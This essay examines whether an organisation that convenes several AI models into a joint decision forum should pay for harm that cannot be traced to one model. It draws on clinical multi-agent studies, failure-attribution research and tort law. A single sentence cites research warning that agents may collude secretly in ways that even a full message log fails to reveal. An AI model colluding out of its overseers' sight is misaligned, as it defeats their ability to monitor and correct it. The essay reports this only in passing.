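# Should the Convener of an AI Decision Forum Pay When Harm Cannot Be Traced to One Model?

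## The convener, the forum and the proposed rule

In an AI decision forum, several AI models, often from different developers, deliberate under set rules and produce one decision or recommendation. An organisation might use one where it would otherwise call a committee, for instance to prioritise patients in an emergency department or to decide an insurance claim. Some of a forum's wrong decisions will injure people. Someone injured by a single program knows which program it was, but after a forum's decision it may be impossible to prove which model caused the harm, because the models read and changed one another's answers while deliberating.

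The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether current liability rules can handle AI harms well, partly because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility for one system. One candidate rule, the *convener default*, would make the organisation that set up the forum (the *convener*) pay by default for *untraceable harm*, whether or not anyone can show that the convener did something wrong. Untraceable harm is harm from the forum's decision that nobody can prove stems from any one participating model.

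### Forums that already exist

The clearest examples come from medical research. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) assembled three councils of four models each and gave them 100 written cases of eye disease. The flagship council had one model each from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model first worked alone and gave a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps. The researchers then hid the models' names, and each model ranked all four answers, including its own. Finally, one of the four models, acting as chair, read the case, the answers and the reviews and wrote the council's single answer.

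A separate AI model graded all the answers against reference answers by ophthalmologists, using a rubric that counted any wrong diagnosis as harmful. It marked 22.5% of the flagship models' individual answers as potentially harmful, compared with 10.0% of their council's answers. A second grading model found more harm in both groups, with a gap of about the same size. So deliberation helped, but not for every model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave potentially harmful answers less often on its own than its council of cheaper, faster models did.

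Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, used a procedure closer to a conversation. Three "doctor" models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took turns in a fixed order, each reading the whole discussion so far before submitting a revised list of diagnoses. A supervising model gave feedback, decided when the list had settled, with a limit of 13 turns, and issued the final version. On 165 difficult published case reports, the mixed team put the right diagnosis first 36.36% of the time, compared with 35.76% for the best team made of copies of one model, a difference of one case. The lead was wider on a collection of rare-disease cases, at 39.31% compared with 36.63%. Neither research group tested its forum on patients.

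Commercial products are moving in the same direction. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes two features of the company's research assistant. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and differ. Council isn't strictly a decision forum, because the two models never respond to each other and don't reach a single decision. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. This produces a single report, but one round of review involves little deliberation.

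### Convener, developer, signatory, victim

The convener picks the models, sets the rules and puts the result to use. The rules include which models see which answers, and this can matter a good deal. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran AI triage teams on 120 real emergency cases under four patterns of communication, including one where every agent read all the others and one where each read only the agent before it. The pattern that left the largest racial gap in the team's decisions varied from model to model. Each team seems to have run on a single family of models, not on models from rival developers, but the convener of a mixed forum must also choose which agents read which.

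The convener is an organisation, with assets and perhaps an insurer, but it could easily be confused with the model that chairs the discussion. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses the word "orchestrator" for an AI agent that hands out tasks to other agents. Such an agent has no money and can't compensate anybody.

The developer is the company that trains and supplies a participating model. It may know a great deal about that model but nothing about the other members of the forum. The human signatory, such as a triage nurse, doctor or claims manager, approves the forum's recommendation so that it takes effect. Signatories usually work for the convener, and they may see only the final recommendation, not the exchange that led to it. The victim is whoever the decision injures. Typically the victim had no say in whether to use a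 forum and has no contract with any developer.

The convener's three jobs can be split among several parties, as they are in Microsoft's Council. Microsoft wrote the procedure and decided which companies' models to offer. According to Microsoft's support page, the customer's administrator must first allow access to Anthropic's models, and the individual user then chooses an output or combines several. A legislature that adopted the convener default would have to say who counts as the convener of a forum that a vendor sells ready-made, and the answer is not obvious. The rule is easiest to assess where one organisation does all three jobs.

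Some related systems have no convener. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan describes chains in which company X's agent hands work to company Y's agent, which calls on company Z's. The agents select one another while the task is running, so no human chose the combination. A forum differs because its convener chose the members beforehand and could have chosen others.

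### Some terms from liability law

Gabison and Xian give working definitions of most of the legal terms, based on American law. Under *negligence*, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, the victim must show only that the defendant's action caused the harm, however careful the defendant was. *Vicarious liability* makes one party liable for a wrong another committed while acting for it, as when a taxi company pays because its driver hit a pedestrian.

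Under *joint and several liability*, each liable party owes the victim the full sum, and the victim can sue whichever one has money. Gabison and Xian describe this as the rule courts fall back on when they cannot separate the causes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, explains that under proportionate liability each defendant pays only for its own part of the fault, even if the other defendant has nothing. Suppose two developers are equally to blame for an injury of $500,000 and one of them is bankrupt. The victim collects $500,000 under joint and several liability and $250,000 under proportionate liability.

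*Recourse* is the right of whoever paid the victim to recover some or all of the money from another responsible party. This right can come from a contract between the two or from the general law.

### What the convener default would require

The rule has four parts: a trigger, a payer, a standard of liability and a set of matters that it leaves open.

The convener default applies when harm cannot be traced to one model. The victim does not have to prove which model was behind the forum's decision, but must still prove that the decision caused the injury. A patient who would have had the same stroke under any triage decision gets nothing. If the evidence traces the harm to one model, ordinary law governs the claim instead, including any claim against that model's developer.

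The convener owes the victim full compensation. The victim doesn't need to sue the developers or identify them.

The standard is liability without proof of fault, so a convener pays even if it chose its models well, tested them together and monitored the results. Some other proposals judge the host of an AI system by its conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026), for example, considers platforms on which thousands of AI agents interact, and argues that an operator's choice to permit unmoderated interaction is a safety decision that courts should assess under the duty of care. Under that approach, a careful operator would not be liable. The convener default is also broader than vicarious liability, which requires a wrong by somebody else, and that may be impossible to prove when harm is untraceable.

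The rule leaves the convener free to share the loss with other parties. It can buy insurance, require each developer to reimburse a third of any payout as a condition of a seat in the forum, and sue a developer if better evidence turns up later. But it cannot make the victim wait for the outcome of its claims against others, or pay the victim less because a developer is insolvent. In practice the contracts will probably matter much more than the lawsuits. A lawsuit that depends on proving which model caused the harm will usually fail, because the convener will have the same trouble proving it as the victim did. An agreement on fixed shares doesn't require that proof, and Gabison and Xian likewise think that the parties to a system of mixed models would benefit from settling liability by contract.

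No statute appears to enact this proposal, and no author seems to have defended it as a whole. The closest published ideas place liability on the developer or manufacturer instead. Srinivasan lists three ways legislators might allocate liability for chains of agents. One is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility, which the developer could overcome with evidence to the contrary. Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, discusses a scheme for robots in which operators and victims are responsible for their own negligence and the manufacturer bears all remaining losses, even when the robot had no defect. Much of any good case for making the convener pay has to come from general tort theory, which was developed with other kinds of accidents in mind.

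### An invented hospital

In a made-up example for comparing rules, a hospital group runs a triage forum of three models from three developers. The group chose the models, wrote the procedure and uses the results, so it is clearly the convener. A nurse signs off on each decision. The forum causes two serious injuries a year, and nobody can trace either to one model.

| Item | Yearly figure |
|---|---|
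| Triage decisions | 10,000 |
| Serious injuries | 2, costing $500,000 each |
| Total harm | $1,000,000 |
| Independent check, run by the convener | costs $200,000 and halves the harm |
| Retraining, by one of the developers | costs $300,000 and cuts the harm by a fifth in each of five identical forums |
| Value of the forum to the hospital group, before counting injuries | $600,000 |
| Value of the forum to patients, before counting injuries | $1,500,000 |

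Five hospital groups run identical forums that include this developer's model, and each forum causes $1,000,000 of harm a year. Retraining the model once a year would prevent $200,000 of harm in each forum, or $1,000,000 across all five. The independent check would prevent $500,000 of harm in the forum described here, but it works only where a convener runs it. If the convener default applied and nobody changed anything, the hospital group would owe its two injured patients a total of $1,000,000 a year.

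All of these numbers are invented. The rate of two injuries in 10,000 decisions counts patients who came to serious harm after a nurse had looked at the recommendation. It can't be compared directly with the 10.0% that Misaghi and colleagues report for their best council, which is the share of written answers that a grading model judged capable of harming a patient.

### Two senses of "residual"

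Economists who write about accidents use the term *residual loss* for the cost of accidents that still happen when every party has taken due care. Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi (2014), in *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties*, study rules that divide this cost among the parties. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, note that tort systems have traditionally put residual liability either entirely on the injurer or entirely on the victim. Both papers are about accidents in general, not AI.

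Untraceable harm includes both residual loss, in the economists' sense, and loss involving carelessness that cannot be traced. In the hospital example, suppose that the first patient arrived with a combination of symptoms so rare that no reasonable test would have covered it. The developers had all tested their models properly, the hospital group had run the forum sensibly, and the nurse had read the recommendation with care. That patient's injury is residual loss. Now suppose that, before the second patient arrived, one developer had shipped an update without repeating its tests on elderly patients. The updated model argued for a lower priority, another model switched to the same position, and the forum ranked the patient too low. The developer was careless, but nobody outside it knows about the missing tests, and nobody can show that the other two models would have decided differently without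 the updated model's argument.

A court would see much the same file in both cases: an injury, a wrong decision, three models, and no proof against anyone. A rule that covered only the first patient would be unworkable, because applying it would require the missing evidence. So the convener default has to cover both patients, and "residual loss" in later chapters includes loss from carelessness that nobody can prove.

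Under this wider meaning, a result that economists derived for careful parties might still hold for the second patient's injury, but it needs a separate argument. If everyone took due care, there is no carelessness to correct, and the main remaining question is how much of the risky activity people engage in. But if somebody was careless and got away with it, the choice of who pays also affects whether that party, or anyone else, takes more care next time.

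Why the proof is missing may matter too. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for liability when people and AI systems act together, says that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. In the hospital example, this applies both to the hospital group, which decides how much of the models' discussion the forum records, and to each developer, which holds the records of its own training and tests. Making the hospital group pay looks fair if it kept no transcript. But if it kept a full transcript and the gap is in a developer's test records, the same rule makes it pay because of missing records that it never controlled.

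## Why harm from a joint decision may have no traceable source

Missing records are the most obvious reason an injury can't be traced to one model, and the easiest to fix. But the hospital group could keep every word its forum produced and still be unable to tell which model caused an injury. Two models may have made the same mistake, or reasonable steps by several models may have combined badly. The voting rule may also have produced a bad decision from sound opinions.

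### Four hospital examples

Suppose one model misreads a patient's potassium as 3.8 when the file says 6.8, which is dangerously high. The other two models rely on that figure, and the forum ranks the patient too low. This injury has a single source, which someone could find within minutes by reading a transcript, but the hospital group stored only the final recommendation. A transcript would be enough to take the case outside the convener default, though it wouldn't show whether the developer had tested its model carelessly.

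Suppose the forum moves a patient up the queue only if all three models agree. Two of them miss the same warning sign on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and vote no. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. If either model had voted correctly, the other's vote would still have kept the patient waiting, so neither mistake counts as a but-for cause. A full transcript showing each model's mistake does not change this result, although some legal doctrines relax the test for this situation.

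Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a way to measure this, as part of a design for investigating multi-agent systems that so far exists only on paper. Investigators rerun the decision with one model removed and note how far the probability of harm falls. Call that fall *v*. They do this for each model in turn, and then with all the models removed together. The measure is

ρ = (*v* for all models together − the sum of the separate *v*'s) ÷ *v* for all models together

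In the ECG example, removing any one model changes nothing, so each model's *v* is 0. Removing all three leaves the patient to a nurse who would have spotted the sign, so *v* for the whole group is 1 and ρ is 1. In the potassium example, removing the model that misread the file prevents the harm and removing either of the others doesn't, so ρ is (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0. A value near 1 means the combination did the harm and no single model was decisive. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the measure. They also don't know how it behaves when some agents duplicate one another and others work in sequence, which may well happen in a forum.

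Harm can also arise when no model makes a mistake. Suppose a blood test tends to read too high in patients with kidney disease. The first model lowers the figure to correct for this and passes it on. The next model makes the same correction again, and the patient's score drops below the threshold for urgent care. Either model would have scored the patient correctly from the original file. Each correction passes the but-for test, because the injury would not have happened without it, but neither was wrong in itself. Arguably, the first model should have labelled its figure as corrected, but that criticism applies at least as much to the forum's procedure, unless the hospital group's rules required labels.

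*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It focuses mainly on security threats such as secret collusion, and warns that even someone who can read every message may fail to detect collusion. An accidental double correction should be easier to find, provided somebody logs the intermediate figures.

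The remaining example depends on the voting rule and is based on a puzzle from courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds both, another finds only the contract, and the third finds only the breach. Two judges find a contract and two find a breach, yet two find the defendant not liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits Kornhauser and Sager with describing the paradox in 1986, and List and Pettit with the first mathematical treatment of what is now called the *discursive dilemma*.

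With three questions instead of two, the group can reach a result that none of its members accepts. Suppose the hospital's protocol allows a patient with chest pain to wait only if the ECG is normal, the pain is unlike heart pain and the medical history is low-risk.

| | ECG normal? | Pain unlike heart pain? | History low-risk? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | No | See now |
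| Model B | Yes | No | Yes | See now |
| Model C | No | Yes | Yes | See now |
| Forum, voting on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can wait |

The forum answers yes to each question by two votes to one and sends the patient to the waiting room, although each model on its own would have had a doctor see the patient at once. Suppose the history was in fact the danger sign. Models B and C both misjudged it, and a different answer from either would have saved the patient. A determined lawyer could use that to build a case against either developer. But both models still correctly concluded that the patient needed a doctor at once, and the hospital group's procedure overrode them.

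The hospital group could have voted on the conclusion instead. But no choice of rule solves the problem in general unless the forum becomes much less collective. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, show that, with perfect information, every outcome of a procedure has an individually responsible agent if and only if the procedure is an "elected dictatorship", in which the decision ends up with one agent. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a related result by Braham and van Hees for settings like the one in the table. The ophthalmology councils of Misaghi and colleagues came close to a dictatorship, because a chair wrote the single answer. A court could hold the chair responsible for every error, but that would reveal little about a case in which the chair accepted a mistake that all its colleagues shared.

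Better logging would make only one of these four injuries, the potassium case, traceable to one model. A full log would still be useful for the other three because it would show what happened, and the hospital group could then drop the unanimity requirement, label corrected figures or change what the models vote on.

### What software can find in a log

Even when a log records what caused a failure, someone has to find it, and researchers have tried to get AI models to do this. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of AI agents, which are models with assigned roles. The teams had been trying to answer practical questions with tools such as web browsers. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure about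 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked AI models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to find the same answers. The models either read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was only 14.2% accurate. Random guessing would have named the right agent 29% of the time for algorithm-assembled teams and 12% for a human-designed team.

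Failures are easier to trace when logs record what each agent read as well as what it wrote, so a convener that stores only its models' outputs keeps an incomplete log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with logs of this kind. An AI investigator that could search the logs identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% and 17% respectively. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

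*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Its software estimates which earlier messages each step relied on and checks whether the step used them faithfully, which helps to separate a new mistake from an inherited one. It then picks the decisive step from the whole log. Averaged over five sets of failures, it identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time.

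These averages overstate the progress that matters for liability. On the Who&When failures of the human-designed team, BLADE found the right step 31.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the best of the 2025 methods under similar conditions. For naming the agent, the figures were 58.6% and 53.4%. The software has therefore become much better at finding the step but only a little better at naming the agent, which a court would use to identify a developer. On the set that most resembles a decision forum, made up of debates between agents, BLADE named the right agent in 59.2% of cases, slightly less often than the simple method of reading the whole log at once.

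The debate failures were also artificial. They come from a larger dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Such errors can be detectable from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple word-based classifier on two other agent systems from the same dataset. It read each step in isolation, so it couldn't compare steps, yet it picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In a different dataset, a similar classifier scored 65.7% on inserted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On natural failures it scored only 20.0%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1, although the two groups of failures also differed in subject matter. Good scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence of how well the software would trace a real injury.

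More fundamentally, these benchmarks assume that each failure has one decisive error. The three datasets in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) label every failed run with one decisive step and one responsible agent. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would turn failure into success, assuming later steps then go right. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. In the ECG example, this puts all the blame on whichever mistaken model spoke first. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Applying the two definitions to the same log can therefore put the blame on different agents.

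BLADE's final stage has to select a step in the log as decisive, because it has no option for "no single step was decisive". It would select one even if given the transcript of the kidney or voting example.

Human experts often disagree too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged every step of 289 runs and could blame as many steps as they liked. Of the steps blamed by at least one expert, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. Much of the disagreement came from different ideas about how the team of agents should have approached the task. Two doctors might likewise disagree about whether a model should have asked for a second ECG.

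*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports more encouraging figures. At least two of its three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of failures in one domain and 91.9% in another. However, a two-to-one majority on one critical error is much easier to reach than unanimity on every faulty step. Such a majority would also be weak grounds for a large damages award if the third expert testified for the defence.

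### Replaying the deliberation with one model replaced

Investigators could also rerun the deliberation with one model replaced and see whether the forum still ranks the patient too low. This gives better evidence than reading the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who labels a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. But even a rerun provides only partial evidence in the case of a forum.

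A model may answer the same question differently each time, which makes a rerun hard to interpret. If the rerun goes well, the replacement may have saved the patient, or the original forum might also have succeeded on a second attempt. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, address this with a placebo. They return a failed run by a single agent to an earlier point, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action in place, and count only the difference in success rates. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 gave stable enough results to use. On the 62 failures among them, the best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

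So a single correction often works, but Canale and Soulis warn that it need not be made at the original cause. In the potassium example, a second model that insisted on rereading the file would have saved the patient, even though it hadn't misread anything.

The exact starting point can also be hard to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and continued from restored copies, using a fixed program in place of an AI model. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools in the environment failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in a sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The differences did not change the final scores, but an investigator who compared only the copies would have wrongly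 concluded that the replay matched the original run.

Models that run on a developer's own servers present a worse problem, because outsiders may be unable to reproduce a run exactly. Sardianos and colleagues add that the developer may change the version without announcing it, so a rerun could test a different model from the one that took part. They recommend that investigators then make no causal claim.

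Even after a perfect restoration, the other models would react to any change. If investigators replace model A, model B reads a different argument and replies differently, and after a turn or two the investigators are studying a different discussion. They can hold the words of models B and C fixed, but then those models are answering an argument that is no longer in the discussion. Sardianos and colleagues would calculate the effect both ways. The result may also depend on whether the replacement is a better model, an empty seat or the original model with its mistake corrected.

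*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for dividing responsibility between steps that interact. The method reruns a step many times, compares the spread of outcomes and assigns shares using the *Shapley value*, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. If investigators apply the Shapley value to the removals in the ECG example, each of the two mistaken models gets half the responsibility and the third gets none. This result doesn't prove that either mistake made a difference, even if it seems a fair way to divide payment. The method's validation so far rests on synthetic cases.

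### How large the untraceable class would be

How often the convener default applies depends on how much proof a court requires before it treats harm as traced. Suppose investigators rerun an injured patient's case 100 times with the original three models, and the forum ranks the patient too low in 60 runs. They then replace model A and run the case another 100 times, and the number falls to 35. If the replacement never turns a right decision into a wrong one, model A made the difference in 25 of the 60 wrong decisions, or 42%. A court that asks whether model A more likely than not caused the injury would answer no, so the harm would be untraceable and the hospital group would pay.

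If the number had fallen to 25, the share would have been 35 out of 60, or 58%, and the same court could have traced the harm to model A. With 100 runs, chance alone could easily move the count by nine in either direction. A court that wanted to be 75% sure would treat both cases as untraceable.

The accuracy scores of attribution software can't replace this calculation, because the software is tested on failures to which someone has assigned a single culprit, and a court doesn't know whether its own case has one. Naming the right agent in two-thirds of test cases therefore doesn't show that a program meets a more-likely-than-not standard in court.

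Logs matter just as much, and investigators can't create them afterwards. Under the scheme that Sardianos and colleagues propose, a sealed and complete log supports only a description of what happened. A claim about causes also requires reruns, and a claim that names a responsible party requires matching records from independent witnesses in separate organisations. If courts applied this scheme strictly, nearly every injury from a present-day forum would probably be untraceable. A court that accepted an expert's best reading of the transcript would trace many more injuries to developers, but would sometimes pick the wrong developer. The hospital group has some reason to keep a good log, because tracing one of its two yearly injuries would halve what it owes under the default.

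Legislators would also need to define "traced." The evidence proves two mistakes in the ECG example, and two causes but no mistake in the kidney example. The convener default covers both patients because neither injury came from one model alone. A rule that applied only when the cause was unknown would exclude both patients, and the kidney patient might have no developer to sue even though the injury was fully explained.

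## Who bears an untraceable loss under present law

Without a convener default, the kidney patient would normally have to sue for negligence and could easily lose. A patient who can't show whose carelessness caused the injury bears the loss. In the hospital example, neither the hospital group nor the developers would owe the two injured patients anything.

The patient has to show that a company, or somebody who works for one, was careless. Proof that a model made a mistake isn't enough, because a model is not a legal person and can't be negligent. A model may miss a warning sign on an ECG even though its developer tested it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask.

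The patient has an easier claim against the hospital group. If the nurse approved a recommendation that any competent nurse would have questioned, the hospital group is vicariously liable, whichever model went wrong. The patient could also argue that the hospital group set up the forum carelessly, for instance by never testing the models together. That claim concerns the procedure, so it can succeed even when no model was at fault. But it fails if the hospital group took reasonable care, and few organisations have run a forum long enough for anyone to know what reasonable care involves. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, norms about reasonable safety practice are still emerging for AI in general.

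Courts have sometimes relaxed these requirements for victims who can't identify the wrongdoer. The best-known examples come from California.

### The unconscious patient

In October 1939, Joseph Ybarra was diagnosed with appendicitis and went into hospital for an operation. He later testified that the anaesthetist had laid him back against two hard objects near the top of his shoulders. He woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and eventually he couldn't lift or rotate the arm. Two doctors who examined him attributed this to a physical injury. Ybarra sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, only some of whom worked for the hospital's owner. He couldn't say who had hurt him, or with what, and the trial court dismissed his case.

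The Supreme Court of California's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) revived Ybarra's suit by applying *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident. The accident must be of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence, its cause must have been under the defendant's exclusive control, and the victim must not have contributed to it. The court applied the control condition loosely. It held that everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the instruments that might have injured him, had to explain what they had done, because they had access to the evidence and he had been unconscious. All the defendants lost a second trial and appealed, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment against them in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

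A patient whom a forum ranks too low is in a similar position, since other people hold nearly all the evidence. The control requirement may not be much of an obstacle, at least in a claim against the hospital group, which chose the models and wrote their rules. The court in *Ybarra* noted that a right of control was by then enough.

The hardest condition to meet is that such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence. Triage is difficult, and careful people get it wrong. Even the best of the ophthalmology councils gave some answers that a grading model marked as potentially harmful. Ybarra, by contrast, had surgery on his appendix and came out with a damaged shoulder, and the court stressed that the quality of the treatment itself was not in question.

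The doctrine might still help when a forum makes an obvious mistake. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle running a red light, where a court could infer fault without examining the vehicle's data. A forum that told a patient with a potassium level of 6.8 to wait several hours might be comparable. The kidney patient, whose score fell just below a threshold, would have a much weaker argument.

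The court limited its holding to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious and under medical treatment. But it remarked that if *res ipsa loquitur* were unavailable to such patients, courts would have to impose liability without negligence to avoid gross injustice. It didn't think this was necessary yet. A supporter of the convener default could argue that it is now necessary for decision forums, because the doctrine won't help most of their victims. But the court was describing injuries that obviously resulted from somebody's negligence, so the argument doesn't extend to the patient whose rare symptoms no reasonable test would have covered.

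### Two hunters, and a drug with many makers

*Summers v. Tice* (1948), decided by the Supreme Court of California, arose when two quail hunters fired at a bird in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, who was in plain view. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The pellet in his eye did most of the damage and could have come from only one gun, but nobody could tell which. The court held that each hunter was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it, because otherwise both could have escaped liability by blaming each other.

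The decision depended on both hunters being negligent. In the example of the careless software update, only one of the three developers was negligent. *Summers* doesn't make the other two pay, and it doesn't help the patient find out which developer skipped its tests. When every model was acceptable on its own, there may be no negligent developer.

The patient would have a stronger case if both the convener and a developer had been careless. Suppose the patient can prove that the hospital group never tested the forum and that a developer released an update without testing it. If either failure could have caused the injury, a court might well shift the burden of proof on causation to both defendants. That would be an advantage over ordinary negligence, but the patient would still need evidence that each defendant was careless.

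*Summers* also helps with the ECG patient's case, in which neither model's mistake was a but-for cause of the harm. The court quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, on cases in which two forces are each sufficient to cause harm. If one of them came from the defendant's negligence, a jury may treat that negligence as a "substantial factor" and hold the defendant liable. Under the hospital's unanimity rule, either mistaken vote was enough to keep the patient waiting, so the but-for test need not defeat the claim. The patient would still have to prove that a developer was negligent.

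The Supreme Court of California dealt with a different kind of uncertainty in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where Judith Sindell didn't know which company had made the drug that she alleged had injured her. Her mother had taken it during pregnancy, and many companies had made it from an identical formula. By four votes to three, the court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the drug her mother took. In a later case, the court held that one manufacturer's 10% of nationwide sales was not a substantial share.

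In *Sindell*, market share was a rough measure of the chance that a company had supplied the drug. A forum's members are already known, so no one needs to estimate who supplied the models. OpenAI's share of the market for AI models does not show whether its model swayed the other two in a particular discussion. The drug companies had also sold the same dangerous product, whereas a convener usually combines different models because their weaknesses differ.

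*Sindell* might apply if several companies sold access to identical copies of a dangerous model and the hospital group had no record of whose copy it used. Even then, the sellers would have to pay rather than the hospital group, which neither made nor sold the model.

### European rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is much more helpful to victims because it makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products without requiring proof of negligence. It replaces a 1985 directive. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet, so a forum can be a product and so can each model within it. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is liable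 for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how other products, including connected ones, are likely to affect it. A forum can therefore be defective even if every model in it is sound. The kidney patient could point out that the forum as a whole corrected the same blood test twice, without having to identify which model should have left the figure alone.

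The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for the components it integrates. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. The victim can claim full compensation from either, and whoever pays can seek recourse from the other under national law. A manufacturer may give up its right of recourse against a small software company by contract, but it can't limit what it owes the victim.

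Component makers are not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. In the voting example, the hospital group's procedure overrode three correct conclusions, so the developers would rely on this defence. If the hospital group counts as the manufacturer, it would probably have to pay, which is close to the result under the convener default.

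The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. If the victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies when a product breaks mandatory safety rules, for example by lacking a log that the law requires, or when there was an obvious malfunction. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions, but victims don't have to explain how an AI system works internally to benefit from them.

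The directive doesn't specify what probability counts as "likely". It presents this test as easier to meet than the usual standard in national courts, which often demand a high degree of probability. In the rerun example, replacing model A would have prevented 42% of the wrong decisions. A court might accept 42% as enough to link the injury to a defect in model A, or it might insist on more than half. The patient can avoid this argument by claiming that the forum itself was defective.

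Some victims would still receive nothing. A wrong decision doesn't prove a defect, because even a good triage system will rank some patients too low. If the hospital group's forum makes fewer serious mistakes than experienced nurses, it may already be as safe as the public can expect. A patient might reply that triage exists to prevent harm from delay, and that courts must consider whether a product designed to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. That argument is plausible but would be weak for the patient with the rare symptoms. In that patient's case, the manufacturer could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

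The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. If a forum of models wrongly rejects an insurance claim and the claimant loses only money, the claimant has to rely on other law. Companies can't claim under the directive.

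### When a convener is a manufacturer

The directive covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, which matters because hospitals are unlikely to sell their triage systems. A product that has never been on the market is covered once somebody first uses it in the course of a commercial activity, and so is a product made to provide a publicly funded service. A public hospital that writes the software for its own forum is therefore probably a manufacturer, even though it trained none of the models.

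If the hospital group buys a finished forum from a vendor, the vendor is the manufacturer and the hospital group is normally only a user. The patient can claim from the vendor under the directive, or from the importer or the vendor's authorised representative if the vendor is based outside the EU. To make the hospital group pay, the patient would usually have to prove negligence or find another basis in national law.

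A buyer can become a manufacturer by presenting the forum under its own name, or by making a *substantial modification* outside the original manufacturer's control. Where product safety law doesn't define that term, it means a change to the product's original performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment and that alters or increases the danger. Replacing one of three models might meet this definition. But if the vendor offers a list of approved models, it has presumably assessed their combinations, and a hospital that chooses from the list probably remains a user.

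Some informal arrangements may not create a new product. A doctor who asks three chatbots the same question and follows the majority has designed a procedure but hasn't developed any software. The chatbots are products, but it would be hard to argue that the doctor manufactured another by counting their answers.

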